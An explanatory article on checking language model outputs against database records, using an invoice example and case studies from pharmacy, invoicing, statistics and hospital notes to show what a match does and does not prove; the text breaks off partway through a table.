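# Checking language model outputs against database records: what a match shows and what it misses

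## What a database check compares and what a match shows

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Companies use LLMs to draft ledger entries, answer questions about account balances and summarise a month's sales. A wrong figure doesn't make a draft read any less smoothly, so many systems compare the model's output with a database before anyone acts on it.

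A typical database keeps its data in tables. Each row is a record of one thing, such as an invoice, and each column is a field, such as the supplier's number, the amount or the date. Some fields accept any number or any text. Others accept only values from a fixed list, which are called codes. *Integrity Constraints (Part 1)* (C. J. Date, 2000) gives a toy example in which a colour may only be red, yellow, blue or green. A company's chart of accounts, which lists every ledger account to which an entry may go, works the same way with many more codes.

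The verification layer is the part of a system that compares the output with the database. It takes a claim from the output, which is one checkable statement such as an amount or a category, and finds the database row or rows that bear on it, called the reference record. Then it passes, blocks or flags the output. In *VerifAI* (2024), Tang, Yang and colleagues define the comparison as a function, verify(g, x), which takes a generated item g and a stored item x and returns "verified", "refuted" or "not related". In one demonstration, they gave ChatGPT a table of Ohio's congressional districts with the incumbents' names missing. Their system found a stored row that agreed with the name ChatGPT supplied for one district, and a row and a text file that contradicted the name for another. The user of such a system also has to specify whether to test the whole row or only one column, and "verified"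 applies only to the columns chosen for comparison.

### An invoice that passes

Suppose a company receives an invoice from supplier 2217 for $4,800, for a replacement compressor. A clerk enters the invoice in the database. An LLM reads the invoice, drafts the ledger entry and books the cost to "repairs", which is an expense account. This is not a silly choice: the old compressor broke and the new one went in where it had been. But company policy treats such parts as equipment, an asset whose cost the company writes off over five years. The verification layer then makes these comparisons:

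| Field | Model's entry | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 2217 | supplier number in the invoice record | match |
| Amount | $4,800 | amount in the invoice record | match |
| Account | number of the "repairs" account | chart of accounts | number exists |

So the entry passes, but it misstates profit. If the company spreads the $4,800 cost evenly over five years and expects no resale value, depreciation is 4,800 / 5 = $960 a year. The right entry would take $960 off the first year's profit (a full year, before tax), but the model's entry takes off the whole $4,800, so first-year profit is 4,800 − 960 = $3,840 too low. Profit is then $960 too high in each of the next four years because the depreciation is missing, which adds up to 4 × 960 = $3,840. The error cancels over five years, but each year's accounts are wrong, and the balance sheet at the end of the first year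 lacks an asset with a book value of $3,840.

### Consistency, correctness and derivation

An output is consistent when it does not conflict with the reference record under the stated matching rule, which is the test for whether two values count as equal. *More on Consistency* (Date, 2019) uses the word in much the same way for a whole database, which is consistent if it conforms to all stated constraints. An output is correct when it is true of the case it describes. The compressor entry is consistent because none of its values conflict with the record, but it is incorrect because the compressor is not a repair under the company's policy.

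An output is derived when the system produced it from the right records by the right operation, so that it would change if those records changed. Suppose supplier 2217 also services the company's machines for a flat $350 a month, and someone asks what the June service cost. The model reads May's row by mistake and writes $350. June's row also holds $350, so the answer is consistent and true, but it isn't derived from June's row. If the supplier had raised the price to $380 in June, the model would still have written $350. One way to test for derivation is therefore to change a record and check whether the output changes with it.

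The $350 answer is a problem even though it was right, because it depended on two prices happening to coincide. In *What a Database Really Is*, an open letter to students on a database course, Darwen (2005) describes a database as a set of statements that its users assume to be true, from which logic yields further statements. If Hugh Darwen is the tutor with staff number 44525, and his home is in Warwickshire, then the home of tutor 44525 must be in Warwickshire. An answer derived this way is right for a reason that will still hold next month, when the two prices may differ.

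Derivation does not guarantee correctness either, since a model that faithfully reads June's row will repeat whatever typing mistake the clerk made there.

### What follows from a mismatch, and from a match

Suppose the check on the compressor entry had failed because the amounts disagreed. The model might have misread the invoice and written $8,400. The entry might be correct but the link wrong, because the verification layer retrieved a different invoice from supplier 2217, for $480 worth of filters. Or the clerk might have typed $4,080 into the database, in which case the model has the right amount and the record is wrong. If the matching rule is sound, a mismatch shows that at least one of the output, the link and the record is wrong, but not which. An unsound rule, such as one that treats "$4,800" and "4800.00" as different, can produce a mismatch even when all three are right.

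Tang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in retrieval. A search can return several stored items for one generated item, some supporting it and others contradicting it, for instance because the search returned the wrong ones. They recommend recording the whole verification process so that a person can later find out whether the stored data, the retrieval or the comparison was wrong.

A match supports less than people tend to read into it. If the output, the link and the record are all right, the values will match, but the inference does not run backwards. A match rules out only the errors that would have caused a mismatch. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

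odds that the claim is wrong, after a match = odds before × P(match | wrong) / P(match | right)

For a misread amount, the fraction is close to zero because a misread figure will rarely equal the stored one, so a match nearly rules out a misreading. When the check is on the account, "repairs" and "equipment" would both pass because both are in the chart of accounts. Both probabilities are therefore 1, the fraction is 1, and a match doesn't change the odds that the account is wrong.

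The fraction also rises when the output and the record share a source. If the clerk's $4,080 came from a smudged scan and the model read the same scan, the model may also arrive at $4,080. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a related case, a working agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. The agent checks each query before running it and checks the result afterwards, for example for missing filters, the wrong period or impossible values. Both checks rely on the same stored definitions of the business's metrics, so both can miss an error in a definition.

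In the same study, the checks raised no false alarms on 140 queries already known to be correct, but they passed some wrong answers. On the development questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong (16.3%), as were 8 of 24 on the validation questions (33.3%). The validation figure could easily be off by fifteen or twenty percentage points in either direction because it is based on only 24 answers. Even 16.3% would be an uncomfortable error rate for ledger entries that nobody looks at again.

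The errors a check misses depend on what the model tends to get wrong and what the check compares. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a verification layer for LLM-written commentary on structured data, with separate tests for different kinds of error. Across 150 outputs from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, before the model could correct itself, one test found a single citation of an evidence identifier that did not exist. Another found 985 cases in which a claim cited the wrong category of evidence. A layer that tested only whether identifiers exist would have reported one error in all 150 outputs. These are counts rather than rates, from one benchmark, but they suggest that a model's score on the tests that are easiest to write can be misleading.

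### Why a system can enforce consistency but not truth

Database theorists described this limit in general terms long before LLMs. Date (2001), in *The Question of Meaning*, considers a table of suppliers. Each row represents a statement that the supplier with a certain number has a certain name and status and is in a certain city. The table has constraints, which are conditions that every update must satisfy. Status must lie between 0 and 100, a supplier in London must have status 20, and no two suppliers may share a number. A user inserts a new row for supplier S6, named Smith, with status 50, in Rome. The system accepts the row because it breaks no constraint. Date's point is that the system cannot check whether such a supplier exists.

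Users understand what being "in" a city means, but the database software has no access even to that; it has only the constraints. Date calls the logical AND of all of a table's constraints the table's formal meaning, and treats it as an approximation to the meaning users have in mind. Adding constraints can improve the approximation, but Date holds that the system can never have the users' exact meaning. The same argument applies if an LLM takes the user's place.

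Documentation from the database vendor Teradata states that "a database can only enforce consistency, not truth." It adds that all truths are consistent, but not all consistent things are true. Inconsistency therefore seems to be stronger evidence of error than consistency is of truth. In the chapter *Constraints and Predicates* of his *Relational Theory for Computer Professionals* (2013), Date holds that a database in an inconsistent state is certainly incorrect, since it cannot correspond to any true state of affairs.

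That certainty depends on the constraints matching how the business works. If the company began giving some London suppliers status 30 last week and nobody has updated the rule, the system will reject a true row. A verification layer is more exposed to such errors than Date's database, because it checks outputs against rows that people typed in as well as rules that they thought through. A failed check on the compressor's amount could therefore have been the clerk's fault.

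Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* that much business software will shrink to a database, a model and an agent (the loop that lets the model act), with the database's constraints as the safeguard. Their evidence for the safeguard is good but limited. They asked Alibaba's Qwen-Plus twenty times to schedule three jobs on three machines. All twenty schedules were well formed but infeasible. Each had a machine doing two operations at once, and eighteen also had operations in the wrong order. The constraints rejected all twenty. The completion times averaged 8.9, close to the true optimum of 9, so anyone who had compared only that number would have found it plausible.

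In another experiment, Lin and colleagues simulated an unreliable planner, which placed 200 operations on ten machines and moved a fraction of them to random slots. With that fraction at 30%, the database rejected 45 placements and stored 155, and the stored schedule was feasible. They describe this as correctness that the storage layer guarantees, but the constraints secured only consistency. About 60 of the placements were random, so the database must have stored about 15 random placements because they broke no rule. The 45 rejected operations were missing from the schedule.

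Lin and colleagues call the database an "arbiter of consistency" rather than an "arbiter of fact" because it can be used to reject any output that conflicts with stored state, but not to detect an invented fact that conflicts with nothing stored. For new facts, they look to outside sources, cross-checks and human reviewers.

Their example of such a fact, an entity that does not exist in the database, does not always hold, because a database can reject some invented entities. Date and Darwen (2014), in *A Survey of The Relational Model*, set out the standard rule that every supplier number in a table of shipments must also appear in the table of suppliers. Under that rule, if an LLM invents supplier 9999 and attaches an invoice to it, the database rejects the invoice. The example does hold where the model adds a new row to the suppliers table itself, as with Smith of Rome, or puts the invention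 in a field that refers to no other table. If the model had written in the compressor entry that the old unit failed on 3 March from overheating, no constraint would have rejected it.

A designer can go further and treat a missing record as a conflict. Date and Darwen adopt the closed world assumption, under which a statement is false if its row could plausibly appear in a table but does not. A verification layer built on that assumption would mark as false any claim about an existing supplier that the suppliers table did not contain, including invented claims. It would also mark as false true claims that nobody had recorded yet, such as one about a supplier who signed a contract this morning. The assumption doesn't help when the model's job is to add records, because every new record is absent until someone adds it.

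The compressor entry is a new record of this kind, and the limit becomes more serious once the entry passes the check. According to Date, once the system accepts the row for Smith, it treats that row as true from then on. The ledger entry likewise becomes stored data, so when the next compressor invoice arrives, a check that compares the model's choice of account with past entries will find a precedent for "repairs".

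## Where the check sits in deployed systems

A wrong entry does least harm if the system stops it before the database stores it, because later checks will treat it as a record. That still leaves open which part of the system should produce each value and which part should test it. Designers have tried four arrangements, sometimes in combination:

- The model writes its output, and other software compares the output with the records afterwards.
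- The model writes a database query beside its own figure, so that software or a reader can compare the figure with the stored one.
- The software that displays the answer marks the figures it has matched to a record and leaves the others unmarked.
- Ordinary code copies the values that the database already holds, and the model writes only the rest.

In a system that checks afterwards, the model writes $4,800 for the compressor invoice and the software looks for a conflict with the invoice record. If code copies the amount from the record instead, there is no model-written amount to check. The model chooses the account in both designs.

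### Comparing after the model has written

A check that runs after the model has finished doesn't depend on how the model works, so a company can add one to an existing system and keep it when switching models.

Amazon Pharmacy, an online pharmacy, has tried such a check on live prescriptions. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe the system, which they call MEDIC. Doctors often write directions in abbreviations and jargon. A technician retypes each direction in plain English, and a pharmacist reviews it before the pharmacy sends out the medicine. MEDIC suggests the plain version to the technician, in three stages:

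1. Hand-written rules expand abbreviations and tidy up the text.
2. A small language model, DistilBERT, labels the parts of the direction: the verb ("take"), the dose ("one tablet"), the route ("by mouth"), the frequency ("once daily") and extra information such as "for pain".
3. Ordinary code assembles the parts into a sentence with the help of a medication catalog. This database lists the parts that a direction for each drug needs and, for some of them, the expected value.

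DistilBERT labels words that are already in the text, so it has less room to invent things than a model that writes the whole direction. If a required part is missing and the catalog holds a value for it, the code fills it in. The software then applies five stop rules. It withholds the suggestion if:

- a part conflicts with the catalog, as when the model extracts "apply" for a tablet that the catalog says to "take";
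- the model has found more than one value for the same part;
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one;
- there is no frequency;
- there is no dose and the medicine is a tablet or capsule.

Only the conflict rule compares a value in the direction with a stored value. The other rules mostly test whether the direction is complete and simple enough to trust. Pais and colleagues mention methotrexate, a drug that can kill a patient who takes it once daily instead of once weekly. If the model made that mistake, the direction would still include a frequency, so a test for completeness would not catch it. The conflict rule would stop it only if the catalog held a frequency for methotrexate, and the catalog has values for only some parts of each direction.

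For an error like this, the doctor's own direction is a better reference record than the catalog. A second function of MEDIC extracts the parts of both the doctor's direction and the technician's typed version, and warns the technician if they differ. In a test, it flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back. It did less well on wrong verbs and dose forms, mainly because the catalog was incomplete. It performed differently in live use, which Pais and colleagues attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

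The stop rules withheld about 20% of MEDIC's suggestions. Amazon rounded that figure to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. MEDIC's closest rival was T5, a model that Amazon had trained on 1.5 million past directions to write the whole direction itself. Reviewers checked both systems' suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have led to a near-miss, which is an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient. T5 made about 1.5 times as many of these errors as MEDIC overall, but only 0.58 times as many on the prescriptions for which MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC did better overall because it withheld suggestions for hard prescriptions, while T5 wrote directions for those too. The comparison somewhat favors MEDIC, because a withheld suggestion counts as no error even though a technician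 then has to write the direction and can get it wrong.

Amazon also ran MEDIC in its pharmacy, in place of an older system that combined rules with machine learning. Near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Authors from Amazon and Stanford measured this by comparing the periods before and after the switch, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed. A near-miss is an error that somebody noticed, so the count would also have fallen if pharmacists had grown less watchful because the suggestions usually looked right. In an account of the work from Stanford University (2025), Mohsen Bayati, one of the authors, calls near-misses "a proxy for errors". The proxy works as long as pharmacists keep catching the same share of errors.

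As a comparison of models, the study is now mainly of historical interest, because the general-purpose models it used for comparison date from 2023. The stop rules would also work with a newer model, but how much they help patients is less clear. In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can turn prescription jargon into plain English but argue that reducing medication errors will take interventions that go further.

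Uber uses the same arrangement for supplier invoices, in a system that was live by August 2025. A model extracts the invoice number, date, amount and other fields from a PDF. Code then applies business rules and compares the fields with existing databases or predefined rules. A reviewer sees the PDF and the extracted values side by side before the invoice goes to the accounting system for approval. Uber first fine-tuned open models (trained them further) on a year of its own invoices. These models learned many of the company's business rules but also made up details in the line items. OpenAI's GPT-4 had not learned the rules but was good at extracting what was on the page, so Uber chose it and put the rules in code.

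Uber's self-reported results are 90% overall accuracy, 70% less handling time per invoice and a 25–30% cost saving over manual processing. Each invoice has 15 to 20 attributes besides its line items. If 90% is the share of correct fields, the average invoice had 1.5 to 2 wrong attributes, enough to justify keeping the reviewer. Uber plans to drop the review for cases where past accuracy has been 100%.

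Uber's logistics affiliate, Uber Freight, has already stopped using people to review routine cases. Its *From paper to payment*, online by May 2026, describes how several LLMs read the proof of delivery that a haulier uploads. They identify the document, extract order numbers, dates and addresses, and look for any stamp or signature the customer requires. The software compares the extracted data with the shipment record and, if everything agrees, triggers payment without human review. Uber Freight claims over 99% extraction accuracy and half as many disputes. These figures come from a promotional page, and nobody outside the company appears to have audited them. The dispute count can also miss overpayments, because a haulier that receives too much money has little reason to complain.

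Uber Freight calls this step "validate against truth" and describes its shipment data as guaranteed. But if the shipment record and the paperwork have the same wrong delivery address, the payment will still go out. Uber's reviewer might have noticed something odd about the delivery, but probably not from the two matching values alone.

### A query beside the model's own figure

To check a figure after a model writes it, software has to work out which record the figure refers to. The model can make that easier by writing a query alongside the figure. Google tried this in 2024 with DataGemma, a pair of models connected to Data Commons, its large collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and national census bureaus.

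*Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* (Chen and Ramaswami, 2024) illustrates the method, which Google calls retrieval interleaved generation. The model writes the question "What is the population of California?" and attaches its own answer, "39 million". Software picks out the statistic and the place, fits them to one of a small set of query templates and fetches the stored number. Chen and Ramaswami say this number then replaces the model's, but the research paper, *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), describes showing the reader both numbers.

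Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model (7 billion and 27 billion parameters) on 101 questions. Their percentages convert to these counts, for the figures on which Data Commons returned a number:

| Outcome | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the database's figure right | 203 | 56 |
| Both right | 8 | 11 |
| Only the model's figure right | 10 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 119 | 31 |
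| In none of these groups | 26 | 8 |
| Total | 366 | 114 |

The 26 and 8 leftover figures equal the numbers of irrelevant queries that the paper reports, so they are probably those cases.

Always replacing the model's figure with the database's would raise accuracy from 5% to 58% with the smaller model and from 17% to 59% with the larger one, but it would also replace some right figures with wrong ones. When only one of the two figures was right, it was the database's in 95% of cases with the smaller model and 88% with the larger. Automatic replacement therefore does more harm relative to its benefit when the model is better, which makes showing both figures more attractive.

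The comparison would have been nearly useless as a pass-or-block check. The models rarely gave the right answer, so a system that passed a figure only when the model's output matched the database record could have passed at most 8 right answers out of 366, or 11 out of 114.

When the database's figure was wrong, it was usually because the translation software had fetched a related statistic instead of the one the model's query described, not because the database contained an error. In many cases, Data Commons lacked the right statistic. The reader then sees a real published number with a link to a real source, so the mistake is hard to spot. Only 23–24% of the queries returned anything, so most of the models' figures went unchecked.

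Google measured all of this itself, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its authors were among the evaluators. In the paper, raters unfamiliar with the project preferred the new answers to those of the ordinary models 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. The authors suspect that the raters simply liked answers that contained statistics. Google released the models for research and warned that they weren't ready for general use.

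The same paper tested a method that fetches the data before answering. One model writes queries, software retrieves the tables, and a second model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) uses them to answer. About 99% of the figures it cited were accurate, but the evaluators judged them against the retrieved tables, so a figure copied correctly from the wrong table would count as accurate. Only 72–76% of the conclusions the model drew from the figures were correct.

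Google's later work on Data Commons also has the model retrieve data before it answers. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a service that lets AI agents query the collection directly. Its first user was the ONE Campaign, an advocacy organisation focused on Africa, which built a tool for searching health-financing data. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, February 2026) announced a free version that runs on Google's servers. These services are live, but neither announcement gives an error rate. Google DeepMind's *Generate answers with real data* still listed DataGemma in August 2026.

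Fetching the database value first is simpler, but it removes one way to catch a bad query. Suppose a model's own figure for a country's unemployment rate is about 5% and the database returns 31%. The database may have returned youth unemployment instead. The DataGemma models' own figures were too unreliable to be much use as a warning, but a model that usually gets such numbers roughly right could help reveal a badly chosen query. To make this comparison, a designer has to get the model's figure before the model receives the stored one.

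### Marks in the display

Readers can't tell which figures in a paragraph came from a database. The display software can show this if the model attaches a record identifier to each figure. As it displays the answer, the software looks up the record and compares its value with the figure. If they match, it adds a mark. If they don't, it can show a warning. A figure without an identifier appears with no mark, as in the World Bank protocol that *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes.

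The display software adds the mark, so a model can't add one itself by writing "verified" or printing a tick. The comparison takes negligible time relative to generating the answer. A false alarm also does less harm than it would if the check blocked the output, because the reader still gets the answer and can look up the figure. If the model leaves out an identifier, the only effect is that a correct figure appears without a mark.

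Readers need to know that the World Bank advises caution with any unmarked number, or they won't understand what a missing mark means. They can also read too much into a mark. In the sentence "the repair cost $4,800", the software would mark the amount for the compressor, and a reader might well think the mark also covers the word "repair".

The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* offers the marks as an option in a chatbot that other organisations can run on their own servers and connect to their own data. The World Bank's version, Data360 Chat, is set up for the Bank's development indicators. Because it is a reference version for others to adapt, it is evidence that such a system has been built, but not of how often readers use the marks correctly.

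### Copying by code

Checking a model's copy of a value makes sense only if the model has to copy it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a team that decided its model mostly didn't have to copy values. The team built a prototype that turns the log of an industrial shift into a summary for the next crew, a dashboard and the compliance records. At first the team gave the model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a text format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. An incoming crew could have seen no pending tasks listed because the model had left them out.

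The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether the log already held the value. It did for more than half of the fields. Code now copies those values, including the time of each event, the ID of the log entry, the operator's description and the severity level the operator assigned. The model handles what needs interpretation: what kind of event an entry describes, whether a problem was still active, which equipment or other identifiers appear in the free text, which follow-up tasks the handover notes contain and where in the summary each entry belongs.

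The new system works in four passes:

1. Code copies the fields, puts the events in order of time and keeps the raw records.
2. The model answers only the questions left to it and attaches each answer to the ID of a log entry.
3. Code builds each record in the summary from the log entry with that ID and adds the model's answers. If the model has also returned a severity that differs from the log's, the code uses the log's and records a violation.
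4. The model links the conclusions in the finished summary to the log entries that support them, with a confidence rating for each. Microsoft describes this pass as the newest and least validated.

A unit test, a short program that checks one property of other code, verifies that each record's severity is the same in the output as in the input. Every summary in the team's test set passes, but the summaries would pass however bad the model was, because the merging code never reads the model's severity. The test is still worth having because it would catch a later accidental change to the merging code.

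The severity check doesn't show whether the operator rated the problem correctly, and it doesn't test the model's judgements. Suppose entry 17 is a leaking pump and entry 18 is a false fire alarm, and the model swaps the two IDs in its answers. The summary then describes the leak as a false alarm, but both severities still match the log. An invented ID is less dangerous because the lookup in the code that Microsoft published would fail. An omission is harder to catch because that code goes through only the entries that the model assigned to a section, so there is no severity to check for an entry that the model leaves out.

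Microsoft's main result is that the share of summaries with every required section filled rose from 0% to 100% on 15 synthetic logs. The intermediate figures of 47% and 73% are therefore 7 and 11 summaries. All the failures after the redesign came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The team fixed them by having code fill an empty section with a note of what the system had examined and that it had found nothing. Microsoft says that readers can now always tell "nothing to report" from a system failure. That seems right when the log itself is empty, but it seems wrong for follow-up tasks, because the model decides whether the notes contain any. If the model overlooks a task, the crew will read that the system reviewed the notes and identified nothing, just as they would if there were no task.

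The result held when the team switched to another model, and the field-by-field analysis took hours rather than days. But the 100% figure measures whether the sections have content, not whether the model's judgements are right. Microsoft also hadn't run the system on real logs or compared its division of the fields with what subject experts expected.

For the compressor invoice, code would copy the supplier number and the amount, but the model could still choose "repairs". Copying therefore prevents only errors that a comparison with the right invoice record would have caught. It does save people from sorting out failed checks on the amount, and it shows a reviewer which field needs attention.

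Microsoft's code receives the log it has to summarise, but a system that uses public statistics to answer questions about the economy first has to find the right series. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approaches this. The model turns a user's question into a structured query to an official agency's database, and the user gets the published figure without the model writing the number itself.

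The IMF had a practical reason for this. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), IMF staff gave a chatbot the same request for the G7 countries' growth rates ten times in one conversation. Tebrake and colleagues report that off-the-shelf tools frequently gave "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". They say StatGPT returns the exact published figure "every time". In an earlier set of slides, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (2025), the IMF promises "no hallucinations", because the system queries a database.

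Both claims are believable about the digits, but they don't cover the choice of query. Someone who asks for a country's growth rate may want growth with or without inflation, in total or per person, and last year's figure may be an estimate that the agency has since revised. The wrong query returns an exact published figure that doesn't answer the question. Tebrake and colleagues seem aware of this, since they ask statistical agencies for better metadata (descriptions of what each series contains) so that queries can be unambiguous. They present StatGPT as an initiative with a roadmap, so it is safer to treat it as a pilot than as evidence from routine use.

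For the copied fields, copying by code also goes a long way towards securing derivation, provided that the code copies from the right record.

### Choosing an arrangement

Copying is the natural choice when the system has already identified the record that holds the value. A comparison is still useful when the model has to read something that isn't yet in the database, such as a scanned invoice or a doctor's note. MEDIC does both: it copies missing parts of a direction from its catalog and stops when an extracted part conflicts with the catalog. Marks help when a person will read the answer, but not when a payment goes out automatically.

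The operators' figures can't be used to rank the designs, because Amazon counted errors that pharmacists caught, Google counted correct statistics and Microsoft counted filled sections. The table therefore compares what each design can and can't detect.

| Arrangement | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare after the model has written | Values that conflict with the reference record | Wrong values where the record holds nothing to compare; valid but wrong codes; errors that the record shares | Staff time for withheld outputs (about 20% of suggestions at Amazon Pharmacy) and for false alarms |
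| Query beside the model's figure | Misremembered figures, if the query finds the right statistic | Real figures that answer a different question; figures for which the query finds nothing | Extra training for the model in DataGemma's case; a query for every figure |
| Marks in the display | Invented or miscopied figures that would otherwise look as reliable as the rest | Wrong words around a marked figure; figures to which the model attached no identifier | Very little computing; readers have to learn what a mark covers |
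| Copy by code | Miscopied values in the copied fields | Wrong judgements; omissions; values from the wrong record; errors in the source | Hours of work to sort the fields; two model calls per summary instead of one in Microsoft's prototype |

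## Extracting claims and choosing the record to check them against

Before comparing anything, a verification layer has to extract claims from the model's text and find the record that each claim is about. Mistakes at either step often produce no mismatch. If the layer fails to extract a statement as a claim, that statement goes unchecked. If it links a claim to the wrong patient or the wrong year, the values can still match, because many patients have a heart rate of 80 and many fees stay the same from year to year.

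A rough formula shows how much these steps matter:

share of wrong statements caught = share extracted × share of those linked correctly × share of those that the comparison detects

If the three shares are 80%, 90% and 95%, the system catches 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68% of wrong statements. A perfect comparison would raise that only to 72%. (The formula leaves out wrong statements that a bad link happens to flag.)

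### Turning text into claims

Suppose a manager asks whether the company has paid for the compressor, and an LLM answers: "We paid Norland Cooling's $4,800 invoice on 20 March." Software can't look up a sentence in a table, so it needs typed claims, in which each part has a fixed role:

| Entity | Attribute | Time | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland Cooling's invoice | amount | not stated | 4,800 | US dollars |
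| Norland Cooling's invoice | payment status | 20 March | paid | none |

The model can declare these claims by filling in a fixed form (a schema) alongside its prose. *VERITYGATE* works this way, and its tests don't cover names or numbers that appear only in the prose. A simple safeguard is to have code list every number in the text that appears in no claim, though this wouldn't catch an undeclared word such as "paid".

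Models also make mistakes when filling in the form. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt and tested whether their answers conformed. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. That rate depends on the mix of models and questions, and Verma didn't use the vendors' own features for enforcing a schema. The most common fault was wrapping the data in the marks used to display text as code. Removing these marks fixed only 48% of the 681 wrapped outputs, and most of the others had text fields that were too long.

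These failures are at least visible, unless the software drops malformed claims and checks the rest. The software in the *VERITYGATE* evaluation did this, and the study didn't keep the original lists, so nobody can now work out how many claims the software dropped.

A claim can also fit the schema and still match no record. In one of Verma's tests, a model had to give an identifier to an entity whose name was a street address. It returned "888_7th_avenue", which failed because identifiers had to start with a letter. "building_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, but so would many other spellings, and a database might contain none of them. If a claim has to point to a record, making the model choose from the database's own identifiers is safer than letting it make one up.

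### Extracting claims with a second program

A second program can read the finished text and extract the claims, instead of relying on the model to declare them. This method also works on text that people wrote. Hospital records are therefore a useful test, because staff write notes about the same events that the hospital's tables record.

*EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 105 notes with 13 tables from an intensive-care database. Annotators marked 4,101 entities in the notes, such as a white blood cell count of 10.0 or the start of an antibiotic, and found that 1,168 (28%) were inconsistent with the tables.

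The team then built CheckEHR, a pipeline in which an LLM divides a note into sections, extracts the entities, works out their times and writes a database query for each. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, CheckEHR correctly classified 61% of the entities that the annotators marked. Of the entities it extracted correctly, it classified 86% correctly. Together, these figures imply that it failed to extract roughly three in ten of the marked entities.

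To find out where the errors arose, Kwon and colleagues gave the pipeline some of the right answers and reran it on a quarter of the test set:

| What the pipeline received | Entities classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The right entities | 76% |
| Also the right kind of time expression and the right tables | 82% |
| Also the values in structured form | 93% |

Most of the errors therefore arose before the pipeline generated its query. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method is still a good way to find a pipeline's weakest step.

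The team's follow-up shows how much coverage depends on what counts as a claim. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) again used 105 notes, probably the same ones, since the number and average length of each type of note are identical. This time the annotators marked 8,042 entities, because they included statements that need some interpretation, such as "BP was stable", which the tables might record as a word or as a series of blood pressure readings. A program that extracted everything on the 2024 list would have covered at most 51% of the new one.

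The new system, EHR-Inspector, extracts entities in two steps because the database has over 14,000 kinds of item, too many to give the model at once. The model first searches the note for items that appear in that patient's records, then for the remaining items, one category at a time. Without the second step, it would miss any drug that the note mentions but the tables lack, which is one of the discrepancies the system is designed to find.

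A filter then removes past history and future plans, because the tables mostly cover the current hospital stay. Without the filter, an operation from ten years ago mentioned in a note would look like a missing record. The filter also removes some entities it should keep. On the validation notes, turning it off raised recall (the share of annotated entities that the system got right) from 77% to 80%, but cut precision (the share of the system's entities that were right) from 72% to 63%.

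With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, EHR-Inspector had a recall of 73–80%, depending on the type of note, compared with 28–49% for CheckEHR with the same model. The scoring was lenient, since another LLM accepted clinically plausible answers that differed from the annotators'. Even so, EHR-Inspector missed or misclassified at least a fifth of the entities.

### What a round trip can hide

Annotating notes by hand is slow. A faster test is to have an LLM turn a record into prose, then extract the values from the prose and compare them with the originals. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, did this with 1,190 heart patients' records, each with 11 attributes such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. An LLM wrote a short clinical report from each record, compared the report with the record and corrected any problems. Given a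 further prompt, the LLM then extracted the values from the report and converted them back to the original codes. Codes had to match exactly, while numbers could differ by less than 0.5.

On average, 94.61% of the fields matched, but only 539 records (45.3%) matched in every field. A hospital using these reports would therefore have at least one discrepancy in more than half of them.

The errors also seem to follow a pattern. A record with one mismatch among its 11 fields scores 10/11 = 90.9%. Of the 1,135 records that scored at least 90%, 539 had no mismatches, so 1,135 − 539 = 596 had exactly one, which is half of all records. If errors had fallen at random across the fields, only about a third of the records would have had exactly one. The same field may therefore have been wrong in many records, but Maliha and Kabir don't break the errors down by field.

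Their sample report shows how the check can miss an error. It describes a woman's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina". In the paper's list of chest pain types, typical angina comes first and "asymptomatic" fourth. If the codes follow that order, the report attributes a classic symptom of heart disease to a patient without chest pain. The extraction step could still find "type 4" and return the code 4, which would count as a match.

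Even if the text omits the number, the same model could make the same mistake in both directions. If it writes code 4 as "typical angina" and later turns "typical angina" back into code 4, the extracted value matches the record although the report is wrong. Maliha and Kabir used both GPT and Gemini but don't specify which model wrote the reports or which extracted the values. Using a different model for extraction would make a repeated mistake less likely, although two models can learn the same wrong convention. It would be better to use a script that looks up each phrase in the dataset's codebook.

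A round trip also misses additions, because it checks only for values that were in the record. The sample report adds that the woman's blood sugar suggests "no immediate concern for diabetes mellitus". No field in the record contains that judgement, so a report could include any number of such additions and still score 100%.

### Linking a claim to a record

Once the software has a claim, it can find the record in one of three ways: by an identifier such as an invoice number, by fuzzy matching (accepting a name that is similar enough) or by a query that a model writes.

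Take the answer about Norland Cooling. That is the name supplier 2217 trades under, but the database has its registered name, Norland Refrigeration. Another supplier has a similar name and an invoice for the same amount:

| Supplier | Name in the database | Invoice | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2217 | Norland Refrigeration | compressor | $4,800 | unpaid |
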